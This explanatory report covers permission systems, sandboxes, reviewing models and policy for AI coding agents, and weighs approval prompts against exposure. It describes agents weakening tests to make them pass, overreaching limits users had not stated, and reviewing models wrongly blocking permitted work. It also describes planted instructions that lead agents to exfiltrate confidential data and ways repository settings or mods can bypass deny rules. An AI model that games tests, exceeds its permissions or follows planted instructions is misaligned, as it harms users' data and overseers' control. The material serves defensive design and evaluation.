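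Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user reviews them and commits or discards them. Meanwhile, the agent's commands work with the changed versions. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a process opens a sensitive file. If a malicious package tries to read an SSH key during a build, the prompt names the key file, and the user's answer can become a rule that applies to any command that tries to open that path.

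In 11 small projects, a routine command such as a code formatter secretly deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code with YoloFS detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, as when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, but the user could still reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed on 10 of the 11 and asked the user about the last. On the 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's interactions with the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks. The interaction count excludes the final review, which could take longer than several prompts if the agent has changed many files.

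Caper, which Wu and colleagues present in *Shall We Approve?*, gives the decision to a reviewing model after each command. It works in four steps:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records its system calls and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and secrets read, and gives this to the reviewing model along with the user's request.
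4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. Caper reported the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and its reviewing model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

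Wu and colleagues extended the YoloFS projects to 102 tasks with a hidden harmful tool and 102 safe twins with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, 35.3% with YoloFS, 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks that includes planted instructions, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode.

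Two details weaken these comparisons. Auto mode used GPT-5.6 Luna as its reviewing model instead of Anthropic's usual one. The YoloFS score appears to leave out the user's final review, which could still reject the harmful changes.

The most useful result comes from changing what Caper's own reviewing model received:

| Evidence given to the reviewing model | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
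|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented as much harm as observing them, but the model stayed suspicious of harmless commands. Observation cleared them.

The extra time is only about half a second for an allowed command, on top of the roughly three seconds the model needs to decide. The larger limitation is that Caper can roll back only its own container. It couldn't restore a table on a remote production server, so it has to keep the network off or restrict access to services such as package registries. A program could also do nothing harmful during the observed run and cause damage later, and neither set of tasks included such an attack.

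### Tracking where data came from

Flowsh, a shell by Kim and colleagues, bases its permission decisions on what a command has read. Sending a request to a website is usually harmless, but not if the request contains a confidential document, and a list of permitted hosts can't distinguish the two cases.

Flowsh gives each file and host a label that records whether its data is trusted and who may read it. A command's label combines the labels of the agent's conversation, every file the command opens and every host it contacts. If any of these inputs is untrusted, the result is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. Flowsh stores the labels with the files, so they carry over to later sessions.

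In the experiments, Flowsh allowed a request only if everything the command had drawn on was trusted or the destination was permitted to read the data. In the example of the planted instruction, the agent has read an untrusted paper and a confidential design document, so its request to the attacker's server meets neither condition. Flowsh blocks the request, and the agent can ask the user to approve a second attempt. Flowsh can still discard file changes after a command makes them, so it holds them in a separate layer until the command finishes. If the changes satisfy the policy, Flowsh then applies them immediately. Otherwise, the user accepts or rejects them as a group.

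Kim and colleagues compared this with a sandbox that allowed everything but asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. They used 17 office and research tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, each with three runs:

| | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Office and research, permissive sandbox | 6.7 | 96.1% |
| Office and research, Flowsh | 1.2 | 88.2% |
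| Terminal-Bench, permissive sandbox | 9.7 | 77.5% |
| Terminal-Bench, Flowsh | 0.4 | 67.8% |

In 39 of 45 runs with an attack, Flowsh's first approval request was for the attack, so a user would see it before growing tired of harmless prompts.

With nobody to give approval, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks, but the completion rate on the office and research tasks fell to 58.8%. Nearly all of that drop came from the 27 tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, only 6 of which were completed. Flowsh also made completed runs 17% to 34% longer. It ended background processes after each command, which caused 21 failures on Terminal-Bench.

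The guarantee covers only what the labels and policy describe. Someone has to label the files and hosts correctly, and GitHub gets a single label although its contents come from millions of people. The tested policy wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong source file in the project, because it restricts changes for only a few files there, such as git's hooks. The approver in the experiment was a program that always answered correctly, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether people make better decisions when a prompt shows where the data came from.

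## Running agents unattended and setting policy for a team

When an agent runs unattended overnight, nobody is there to approve a blocked host or an unfamiliar command, so a permission prompt is either treated as a refusal or stalls the run until morning. The agent also can't ask which branch or database the user meant, and nobody interrupts it when it heads in the wrong direction. The developer has to settle these questions before the run starts.

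### What Claude Code does when nobody answers

Scripts start Claude Code with `claude -p`, which takes a request, runs it without the terminal interface and prints the result. By default, the run uses manual mode and refuses any call that would have needed the user's approval. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.302, some scripted runs could start in auto mode, for example when telemetry was off, so it is safer for a script to set its mode explicitly.

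A refusal doesn't end the run, so a job can finish without having done its work. With the `stream-json` output format, the final message lists the refused calls under `permission_denials`, which the script should check.

Programs built on Anthropic's Agent SDK can supply their own code to answer permission requests, and the run waits for that code to respond. The option `--permission-prompts none` removes the wait. Anthropic says the option also tells the model that nobody can approve the request, so the model should not retry it.

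A terminal session left open overnight in manual mode stops at the first prompt. In auto mode, repeated blocks pause the session until the user returns, whereas a scripted run continues. The prompt for deleting a critical location, however, expires. After three of these prompts go unanswered, Claude Code immediately refuses any further deletions of critical locations.

### Three ways to work without a person

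The most predictable choice is to refuse everything the developer has not approved in advance. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode does this, and the nearest equivalent in Codex is the approval policy `never` with a sandbox. This approach suits a job whose commands the developer can list. If the list omits a command the job needs, the job fails, but the failure is visible and usually harmless.

A reviewing model can handle commands that nobody foresaw. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight. An agent studies errors in the driving software, proposes a change, runs experiments and repeats. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started one at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which someone can review before merging.

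These tasks suit unattended work because the agent can use a score to check whether the software is improving. The score doesn't measure whether the agent's commands were safe, and unsafe commands that the reviewing model misses matter more when nobody is watching. Scripted runs also skip the prompt that normally appears before the first file read outside the project. The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` blocks such reads by the file tools.

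The third choice is to run the agent in bypass mode inside a container or virtual machine that the job destroys afterward. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* recommends a new container for each one-off task. Containers share the host computer's kernel, so their isolation depends on how they are set up. Anthropic rates the isolation of correctly configured virtual machines as excellent, but they are slower and more complex. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

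Destroying the container removes the damage inside it but does not undo a pushed branch, an uploaded file or a deleted remote database. Bypass mode is therefore reasonable only if the container holds no credential that could do serious harm and a firewall limits where it can connect. Anthropic's *Security model* makes customers who host their own sandboxes responsible for the container image and its outbound connections. As a small safeguard, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode as the root user on Linux and macOS unless it detects a sandbox around it.

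A job with a fixed command list still benefits from a disposable container, because an approved test command can run any code.

### A nightly dependency update

Suppose the team with the customer table wants to update its JavaScript packages every night. A fixed script can do most of this without an agent by running `npm update`, which installs newer versions within the ranges that `package.json` permits, and then running the tests. The agent is useful only if an update breaks something, so the job starts it after the installation. The agent can then work without access to the package registry or the git server.

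| Step | What happens | Permitted hosts | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | A script clones the repository, installs updates and runs the tests | Git server, npm registry | Read-only repository token, deleted before the installation |
| Repair | If the tests fail, the agent fixes the code | Model provider | Model key, held by a proxy outside the container |
| Publish | A script in a second container pushes a branch and opens a pull request | Git server | One-hour token for this repository |
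| Review | A person reads and merges the change | | The reviewer's own login |

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex similarly separates setup from the agent's run. Setup can use the network and the configured secrets. According to OpenAI, Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts and, by default, keeps the agent offline.

The first two steps run in the same new container, which runs as an ordinary user and has no production password or cloud login. Its environment variables need checking too, because build servers often use them to pass tokens to jobs. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* addresses the same problem on developers' machines by starting the agent through a wrapper that gives it a clean environment. The proxy in the table follows a pattern Anthropic recommends, in which the agent can call a service but never receives the credential.

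The script starts the agent with this command:

```sh
claude -p "Package updates broke the tests. Fix the code in src/ and test/ \
so that npm test passes. Do not delete or weaken tests. \
If you cannot fix the problem, explain why." \
  --bare --setting-sources user \
  --permission-mode dontAsk --permission-prompts none \
  --allowedTools "Edit(src/**),Edit(test/**),Bash(npm test),Bash(npm run lint)" \
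  --output-format stream-json --verbose
```

The options `--bare` and `--setting-sources user` prevent Claude Code from loading hooks, extra tools and settings from the clone, where a package's installation script could have changed them. Bare mode also skips `CLAUDE.md`, so the limits have to be included in the request.

The allow rules keep an ordinary run on task, but only the container and its firewall limit what an edited test can do.

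The publishing script copies only a patch, a text record of the changes, out of the old clone and applies it to a fresh one, because code from a new package could have altered git's configuration in the old clone. The script rejects the patch if it touches anything except `src`, `test` and `package-lock.json`, which records the exact package versions. This protects the files that control what the build server runs, regardless of which command changed them.

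A repository token usually covers every branch, so the git server should protect `main` and the release branches. It should reject direct pushes to them, require passing tests and a person's approval, and give the job's account no exemption. These rules matter more if the team uses auto mode and lets the agent push, because the reviewing model permits ordinary pushes to `main` by default. The model does block merging a pull request that no person has approved, approving the agent's own pull request, and disabling the build server's checks, but the server's rules still apply if it misses a violation.

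The reviewer can't sensibly read thousands of changed lines in `package-lock.json`, so the script should list each package with its old and new version, along with any refused calls. The reviewer should read changes to tests most closely, because weakening a test is often the easiest way to make it pass. A new pull request every morning would tend to make reviewers inattentive, as frequent prompts do, so the job should update its existing pull request until someone merges or closes it.

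### What a repository may decide

A team can share permission settings by committing them to the repository, but everyone who later opens the repository receives them too, including people who know nothing about its authors. Claude Code therefore treats settings differently depending on whether they restrict or grant access:

| Setting in the repository | In an interactive terminal session | In a `claude -p` run |
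|---|---|---|
| Deny and ask rules | Apply immediately | Apply |
| Allow rules and access to extra folders | Apply after the user trusts the folder | Ignored unless someone has already trusted that exact folder |
| Accept edits or plan as the starting mode | Applies | Applies |
| Auto or bypass as the starting mode | Ignored | Ignored |
| Instructions that loosen the reviewing model's rules (`autoMode`) | Ignored | Ignored |
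| Hooks | Run after the user trusts the folder | Run without a trust dialog |

Permission prompts protect developers from what a repository's contents might lead the agent to do. If a file in the repository could turn prompts off, its author would decide how much protection everyone else had. The agent and the project's build scripts can also edit repository files, so either could then turn off prompts for later commands. Developers who want fewer prompts therefore have to change this in their personal settings or on the command line.

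The order in which the harness reads settings also matters. Crosley, a software blogger, describes a Claude Code bug from March 2026 in which a repository's settings took effect before the harness had checked whether the user trusted the repository. Codex loads a project's configuration only after the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Google's *Trusted Folders* says that in an untrusted folder its Gemini agent ignores project settings and `.env` files and prompts before every tool call.

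Trusting a folder permits more than many developers expect. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs showed that in both Codex and Claude Code, a trusted repository could run its own code before the user typed a request, without a model response or an approved command. An unfamiliar repository therefore belongs in a disposable container from the start.

Scripted runs show no dialog where a user could refuse to trust a repository. In a freshly cloned repository, `claude -p` ignores the project's allow rules but still runs the project's hooks and connects to its MCP servers. If the job then fails, the team may notice only that the allow rules were ignored. Anthropic advises deciding what an unfamiliar repository may run before using `claude -p` in it. The command for the nightly job excludes both hooks and MCP servers.

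### Controls for an organization

An organization can deploy managed settings, which override the developer's and the project's settings, apart from a few security settings where a stricter local value still counts. This file for developers' laptops adapts an example from Anthropic:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)", "Bash(gh pr create *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(npm publish *)", "Read(./.env)"],
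    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

The ask rules make Claude Code prompt before it pushes or opens a pull request, even in auto mode. The second-to-last setting disables bypass mode, and the last makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules from developers and projects.

That last setting discards a project's stricter rules along with its overly permissive ones, so the administrator has to copy any that matter. It also makes Claude Code ignore `--allowedTools`, which would break the nightly job if its container used the same file. The job's image therefore needs its own managed file, with the deny rules and the job's allow rules. A container designed for bypass mode also needs a separate policy.

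Without this setting, developers can add to the organization's lists but not remove entries, according to Anthropic. Adding to the reviewing model's instructions can still weaken a policy, because a developer's `allow` entry can override an organization's soft-deny entry. A firm ban therefore needs a managed deny rule. Managed settings also make deny rules more dependable. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

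A policy can also fail to reach a session. Administrators can deliver it from Anthropic's console, through device management or as a file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains a policy and ignores nearly everything in the others without a warning. A session in Anthropic's cloud doesn't read a policy file on the developer's laptop. Someone should run `/status` in each kind of environment to see which source is in use.

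Other vendors offer similar controls. OpenAI lets administrators restrict Codex to particular approval policies and sandbox settings, so they can prohibit the `never` approval policy and the full-access sandbox setting. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* describes VS Code policies that override user and workspace settings.

Administrators need a record of what the policy stops. Claude Code's denial notice leaves out the command, but a `PermissionDenied` hook receives the exact input and can save it. Claude Code can also export session and tool records through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, according to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*. Codex can export each approval decision and whether it came from the user or the configuration, but this is off by default. Commands may contain secrets or personal data, so the organization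 has to limit who can read the logs.

### How four organizations divide the decisions

Vorwerck's account, published by Anthropic, covers three companies that rely on auto mode but don't let it approve every action. Engineers at Nuro deny recursive deletion in their settings, and Zhou checks each code review that Claude writes on his behalf before it goes out. Before auto mode existed, he built a hook that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Such a hook is another option for unattended work if someone is on call.

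At Gusto, the payroll company, an engineer who works on production infrastructure switches to accept edits mode and checks each tool call by hand. Requests to the company's MCP servers also pass through a proxy that limits what agents can do there.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He considers telemetry and standard workflows essential and says that letting everyone build their own without telemetry "would be very dangerous".

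Gusto analyzed its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 and found a denial in about 10% of them. That figure alone doesn't support Vorwerck's claim that the reviewing model is useful without hindering legitimate tasks, because the denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. Gusto would have to read a sample of the denials to find out how many were correct. None of the three companies reports how many harmful actions got through.

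PegasusAI Studio, a service scientists use to run large computations on shared machines, is more cautious. In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist" the agent only proposes changes, at "approve" it acts but needs confirmation for riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it acts alone. The default is "approve", and the team has not moved any kind of action to "autopilot".

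At the default level, the agent can edit the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because changing a shell profile or its own configuration could alter its permissions. The agent always needs approval to submit a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands.

In the main deployment, each user gets a separate container and, at the start of every session, a new token for submitting jobs. The agent uses that token and has no account of its own, so it can't exceed the user's privileges, but the job scheduler logs its jobs as the user's. Separate usage records cover the agent's activity, and Studio stores prompts and command text only if the user consents. Thareja and colleagues' case studies show these controls working in real projects but don't measure how much harm they prevent.

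### Testing a policy with harmless commands

A policy needs testing in the environment where it will run. The tester makes a disposable clone with a dummy `.env` file and asks the agent to run each command exactly as written. These are the expected results for the laptop policy and the nightly job:

| Probe | Laptop in auto mode | Nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Runs | Runs |
| `npm test` | Runs after review | Runs |
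| `git push --dry-run` | Prompts | Refused |
| `npm publish --dry-run` | Refused | Refused |
| `cat .env` | Refused | Refused |
| `curl https://example.com` | Runs after review | Refused |

With the `--dry-run` option, git and npm simulate a push or publish without carrying it out, so these probes do no damage if a rule fails. If the model declines to run a command or changes it, the test doesn't show how the harness would have handled the original, so the tester has to confirm in the transcript that the agent attempted the exact command.

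One control can also hide a fault in another. The nightly job blocks `curl` before any request reaches the firewall, so the tester should run the same command directly in the container's shell, where the connection should fail. The short-lived token needs its own check, such as a direct push to `main` in a test repository with the same branch protection.

Two more tests check whether bypass mode is blocked. On a managed laptop, Claude Code should not start a session in bypass mode when it is launched with `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` or when it opens a test repository whose settings file requests that mode.

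The team should repeat the tests after each upgrade, because defaults change. Before version 2.1.211, for example, the reviewing model allowed pushes only to the working branch, branches that Claude had created and, for routine changes, the default branch. It now allows pushes to almost any branch of the repository. Tests that depend on the reviewing model need several runs, because its decisions vary.

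### Signs that a policy is failing

Several trends in the logs and settings suggest that people are working around a policy or that it no longer fits their work:

- Allow rules become broader, especially for interpreters, package runners or the whole shell.
- More sessions use bypass mode or run commands outside the sandbox. If developers do this to finish ordinary tasks, the policy probably blocks too much.
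- Developers retry nearly every denied action. Either the denials are mistaken or people have stopped reading them.
- Denials for one destination rise suddenly. The reviewing model may not know about a new internal service, or an agent may be following a planted instruction.
- Denials fall to zero. A broad allow rule may be approving commands before review, or the log may have stopped working.
- Unattended jobs report success but list refused calls, or reviewers merge their pull requests within seconds.
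- Job tokens gain permissions or last longer, and the list of permitted hosts only grows.

If a legitimate task keeps getting blocked, the administrator can add a narrow rule or describe the missing service to the reviewing model. If a job has gained access it doesn't use, the administrator should remove that access before changing the prompts.

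## Weighing time saved against exposure

Removing permission prompts saves developers time but lets more commands run without a person's approval. Whether this is worthwhile depends on a few quantities that a developer can estimate. A rough calculation shows which estimates could change the choice of mode, though it can't predict next year's losses.

### Expected loss and the cost of prompts

Expected loss is the average damage over a given period:

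> expected loss = commands run × chance that a command is dangerous × miss rate × loss within reach

"Commands run" means the commands an agent submits for checking. "Loss within reach" is the average damage from one dangerous command that passes the check, given what the session can access. An inventory of what the session can reach lists worst cases, so this average is normally well below the highest entry.

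Prompts cost time:

> cost of prompts = number of prompts × seconds per prompt + cost of interruption + cost of waiting

When a confirmation prompt interrupts developers, they need effort to get back to their other work and can make mistakes as they do. The agent also sits idle until someone answers. Using a model that reviews commands avoids most of this interruption and waiting, but the commands it blocks by mistake take time too.

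### A worked example

Suppose one developer works under these conditions:

- **Prompts (assumed):** manual mode shows 200 prompts a day, and each takes 10 seconds.
- **Working days (assumed):** 250 a year, with the same 50,000 commands in every mode.
- **Danger (assumed):** one command in 10,000 is dangerous.
- **Miss rates (measured):** people miss 86.4% of dangerous commands and the reviewing model misses 11%, as in Anthropic's tester study.
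- **Mistaken blocks (partly measured):** the reviewing model blocks 0.4% of safe commands, as in Anthropic's March test, and each block takes two minutes to sort out, which is an assumption.
- **Loss within reach (assumed):** a dangerous command that runs costs 40 hours of work on average.

The prompts take 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) a day, or 139 hours a year. The agent proposes five dangerous commands in a year. About 4.3 pass human confirmation, 0.55 pass the reviewing model, and all five run in bypass mode.

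The 11% miss rate is for plainly dangerous commands. For actions that went beyond a limit the user had not stated, Yang and colleagues measured a miss rate of 54% in Claude Code. If all five dangerous commands in a year were of that kind, 2.7 would pass. The measurement covers only 24 actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 35% and 72% (a 95% Wilson interval), which gives 1.8 to 3.6 commands a year. A real year would probably contain both kinds. With two plainly dangerous commands and three that went beyond an unstated limit, 1.8 would pass.

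The table adds the time and the expected loss, then repeats the sum with the loss within reach cut in half:

| Check and miss rate | Dangerous commands that run | Hours spent on prompts or mistaken blocks | Total cost at 40 hours per dangerous command | Total cost at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-command confirmation, 86.4% | 4.3 | 139 | 312 hours | 225 hours |
| Reviewing model, 11% | 0.55 | 7 | 29 hours | 18 hours |
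| Reviewing model, 54% | 2.7 | 7 | 115 hours | 61 hours |
| Bypass mode, 100% | 5 | 0 | 200 hours | 100 hours |

### Which assumption changes the choice

Halving the loss an agent could cause is worthwhile even though it doesn't change the ranking of the modes. It reduces the expected loss in every mode, and a developer can often do it once by replacing a password or logging out of an account.

The choice between bypass mode and a reviewing model depends on the size of the loss. At the 11% miss rate, the reviewing model stops about 4.5 of the five dangerous commands and takes up seven hours of the developer's time a year. It is worth using if each dangerous command would cause a loss equivalent to more than about an hour and a half of that time, or about three hours at the 54% miss rate. Losses can be smaller than that in a disposable container with nothing valuable inside, but they rarely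 are on a developer's laptop.

Inattentive confirmation is the worst option in the example, worse even than bypass mode. It takes 139 hours a year and prevents only 0.7 dangerous commands, so it beats bypass mode only if each dangerous command does damage equivalent to more than about 200 hours of work. The reviewing model does better than both, so this result is no reason to use bypass mode on a laptop.

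The choice between a person and a reviewing model depends mainly on which misses more dangerous commands. If the person does, manual mode is worse however large the damage is, because it also takes longer. But people's miss rates vary widely. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who confirmed every action missed about 40% of the overreach. At that rate, two dangerous commands would pass in the example, compared with 2.7 for a reviewing model with a 54% miss rate. Manual mode would then be worth the extra time if each dangerous command did more than about 190 hours' worth of damage.

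Those participants saw seven overreaching actions among 18, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one in 10,000. Their miss rate is a better guide to a short production task, where the developer expects trouble and reads ten commands closely. Confirming them at a minute each takes ten minutes, which is worth spending when a mistake could delete customer records.

Mistaken blocks can also change the result. On a set of banking and Slack tasks containing planted instructions, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's reviewing model blocked about 12% of authorized actions. At that rate, the developer in the example would face 6,000 mistaken blocks a year. Handling them at two minutes each would take 200 hours, more than the prompts take in manual mode. The reviewing model's total would then be 222 hours at the 11% miss rate, slightly more than bypass mode's 200. The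 real total is probably much lower, because the tasks tested did not involve coding and an agent often finds another way to proceed without the developer's help. A team can check by counting its own mistaken blocks for a week.

The weakest assumption is that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, because the staged tests and flagged sessions don't give a rate for ordinary work. If the true rate were one in 100,000, then to beat bypass mode the reviewing model would have to prevent losses of about 15 hours per dangerous command, instead of an hour and a half.

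### What a prompt costs beyond the click

Ten seconds per prompt is a reasonable middle estimate. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or eight seconds each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the screen. At 39 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take more than two hours.

The assumption of 200 prompts is on the high side for a single session. Anthropic writes of "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. It also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is four hours a day over a five-day week, so 200 prompts a day would mean one every 72 seconds. A developer who uses a sandbox or a few good allow rules should see far fewer.

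The time saved is not proportional to the number of prompts removed. Another group in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that a reviewing model had not approved. This group had 44% fewer prompts than the group that confirmed everything but spent only 16% less time. The remaining prompts took longer on average, about 12 seconds each, probably because the model had removed the easy decisions.

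Interruptions also cause errors that may not show up in measurements of time. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 students repeatedly perform seven steps in a fixed order, with occasional interruptions to type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students resumed at the wrong step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Response times changed less, so students lost their place without slowing down much.

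A developer who is only watching the agent has no other work for a prompt to interrupt. The result applies better to someone writing code in another window, though even then a laboratory task is a loose guide. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber examined 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers and found that coding began within a minute in only 10% of them. Resuming a programming task after a break is harder than resuming after a prompt, so a minute is too much to add to every click. But if one prompt in ten added an extra minute, the daily total in the example would rise from 33 minutes to 53.

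Waiting affects the developer as well as the agent. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about waiting for agents (*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 2026). Ten often watched the agent work, which let them catch some errors but felt like wasted time. Eleven had switched to another work task, and seven had turned to their phones or social media. One said they missed the end of a run "all the time" even when watching for it.

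Permission prompts make it harder for a developer to do other things while the agent runs, because the developer can't predict when it will need an answer. If the developer leaves for a 30-minute meeting and a prompt appears after one minute, the agent waits 29 minutes for a decision that takes ten seconds.

### Long tasks and parallel agents

Confirmation is more disruptive on long tasks because they contain more steps and developers want to do something else while they run. The Gusto engineer who checks production actions by hand works with Claude Code in bursts of about 20 minutes, according to Vorwerck, so his checks cause little delay. During an overnight run, the same checks could leave the agent waiting for most of the night.

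Even before auto mode existed, people confirmed less as tasks became more complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones among its API customers. One explanation it gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as steps multiply. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

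A developer who runs several agents in parallel has to answer prompts from all of them. If each agent works for 50 seconds and then needs a ten-second answer, three agents take up half of the developer's time and six take up all of it. This is the best case, in which no two prompts arrive together. In practice, some agents would have to wait while the developer answered others.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers, who most commonly ran three agent sessions at once. Many had started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for one. They then failed to notice when agents stalled or needed input, and lost track of which session was doing what. One developer who ran five or six agents at once described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

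Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. In a test with 16 developers, participants using it completed 63% more short coding tasks per unit of time and supervised one more agent at their peak. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A better display can therefore shorten the queue of prompts without improving developers' answers to them.

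The assumption that every mode handles the same number of commands also does not hold when a developer runs sessions in parallel. Suppose auto mode lets the developer in the example run three sessions instead of one, and the number of commands triples. At the 11% miss rate, about 1.7 dangerous commands would run each year, fewer than the 4.3 with a single manually confirmed session. At the 54% miss rate, about 8.1 would run. The developer would get more work done, but colleagues whose files the agents might delete would face the added exposure without that benefit.

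### Whether fewer prompts lead to more finished work

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't state the comparison group or period, or report any adjustment for differences between users. Before August 2026, users had to choose auto mode themselves, and developers who already produced more may have chosen it sooner. Their employers may also have had better tests, or projects better suited to agents.

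In the example, clicking takes 33 minutes, or about 7% of an eight-hour day, which is too little to explain the 25% increase. If auto mode caused the whole increase, most of it would have to come from less waiting, fewer interruptions or more parallel work. Those effects are plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate them from differences between the users.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of January 5, 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used either one. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more than that estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The increase showed no clear sign of fading by late April.

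To test the method, Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, as expected if the method works. They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of tool use than in weeks with none, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more days. They treat this pattern as an association because heavy-use weeks may have contained easier or more plentiful coding work.

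The 24% and 25% figures are similar but don't support each other, because the Microsoft study compares using a command-line agent with not using one, rather than comparing permission modes. The study period ended five weeks after Anthropic first released auto mode as a preview, so most of the increase came before auto mode was available. Self-selection is also a concern. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than engineers who had created none and, among those who tried it, 31% higher odds of continuing. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

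Counting pull requests also overstates the benefit if the extra ones are small or less useful. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%.

Randomized trials, which should settle such questions, have become hard to run. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools. In its follow-up (METR, 2026), developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks that they didn't want to do without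 it. METR therefore considers the results a poor guide to the true speedup, which it thinks is probably larger. Developers who worked on something else while the agent ran also struggled to report how long a task had taken. A trial of permission modes would have the same problem, because much of the expected benefit of fewer prompts is that developers can do other work while the agent runs.

### Why an average describes rare losses poorly

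The average loss of 40 hours per dangerous command in the example could describe very different risks. Each command might require about a week of repairs. Or 99 out of 100 might require one hour, while the hundredth destroys a production database and its backups and requires 3,900 hours.

In the second case, with an 11% miss rate, the developer would suffer the large loss about once in 180 years. A developer who judged the settings by experience would therefore conclude that the risk was negligible. A company with 200 such developers would average about one large loss a year, with a 67% chance of at least one. The company therefore can't rely on its developers' impressions to judge the risk, even if each reports them accurately.

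Using an average also makes sense only if time saved in good years can make up for losses in a bad one. It can make up for a lost afternoon, but a small company that permanently loses its customers' records may go out of business before it can recover. The estimate is least reliable for the rare disasters that matter most, because a few dozen test cases are too few to measure how often a one-in-a-hundred disaster occurs.

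For irreversible actions, it is better to set a limit on acceptable harm before weighing time saved against exposure. If the worst possible effect is unacceptable, the developer should remove the access that makes it possible, regardless of the average harm. Other irreversible actions may be rare enough to confirm carefully. Anthropic used a model to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls from many kinds of agents, and it labeled only 0.8% as irreversible. The share among shell commands may differ, but at that rate, the 50,000 commands in the example would include 400 irreversible ones a year. Spending a minute on each would take less than seven hours, compared with 139 hours for confirming every command.

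For the developer adding a phone number field, limiting the GitHub token to the one repository would remove most of the risk of publishing the company's source code without adding any confirmation prompts.
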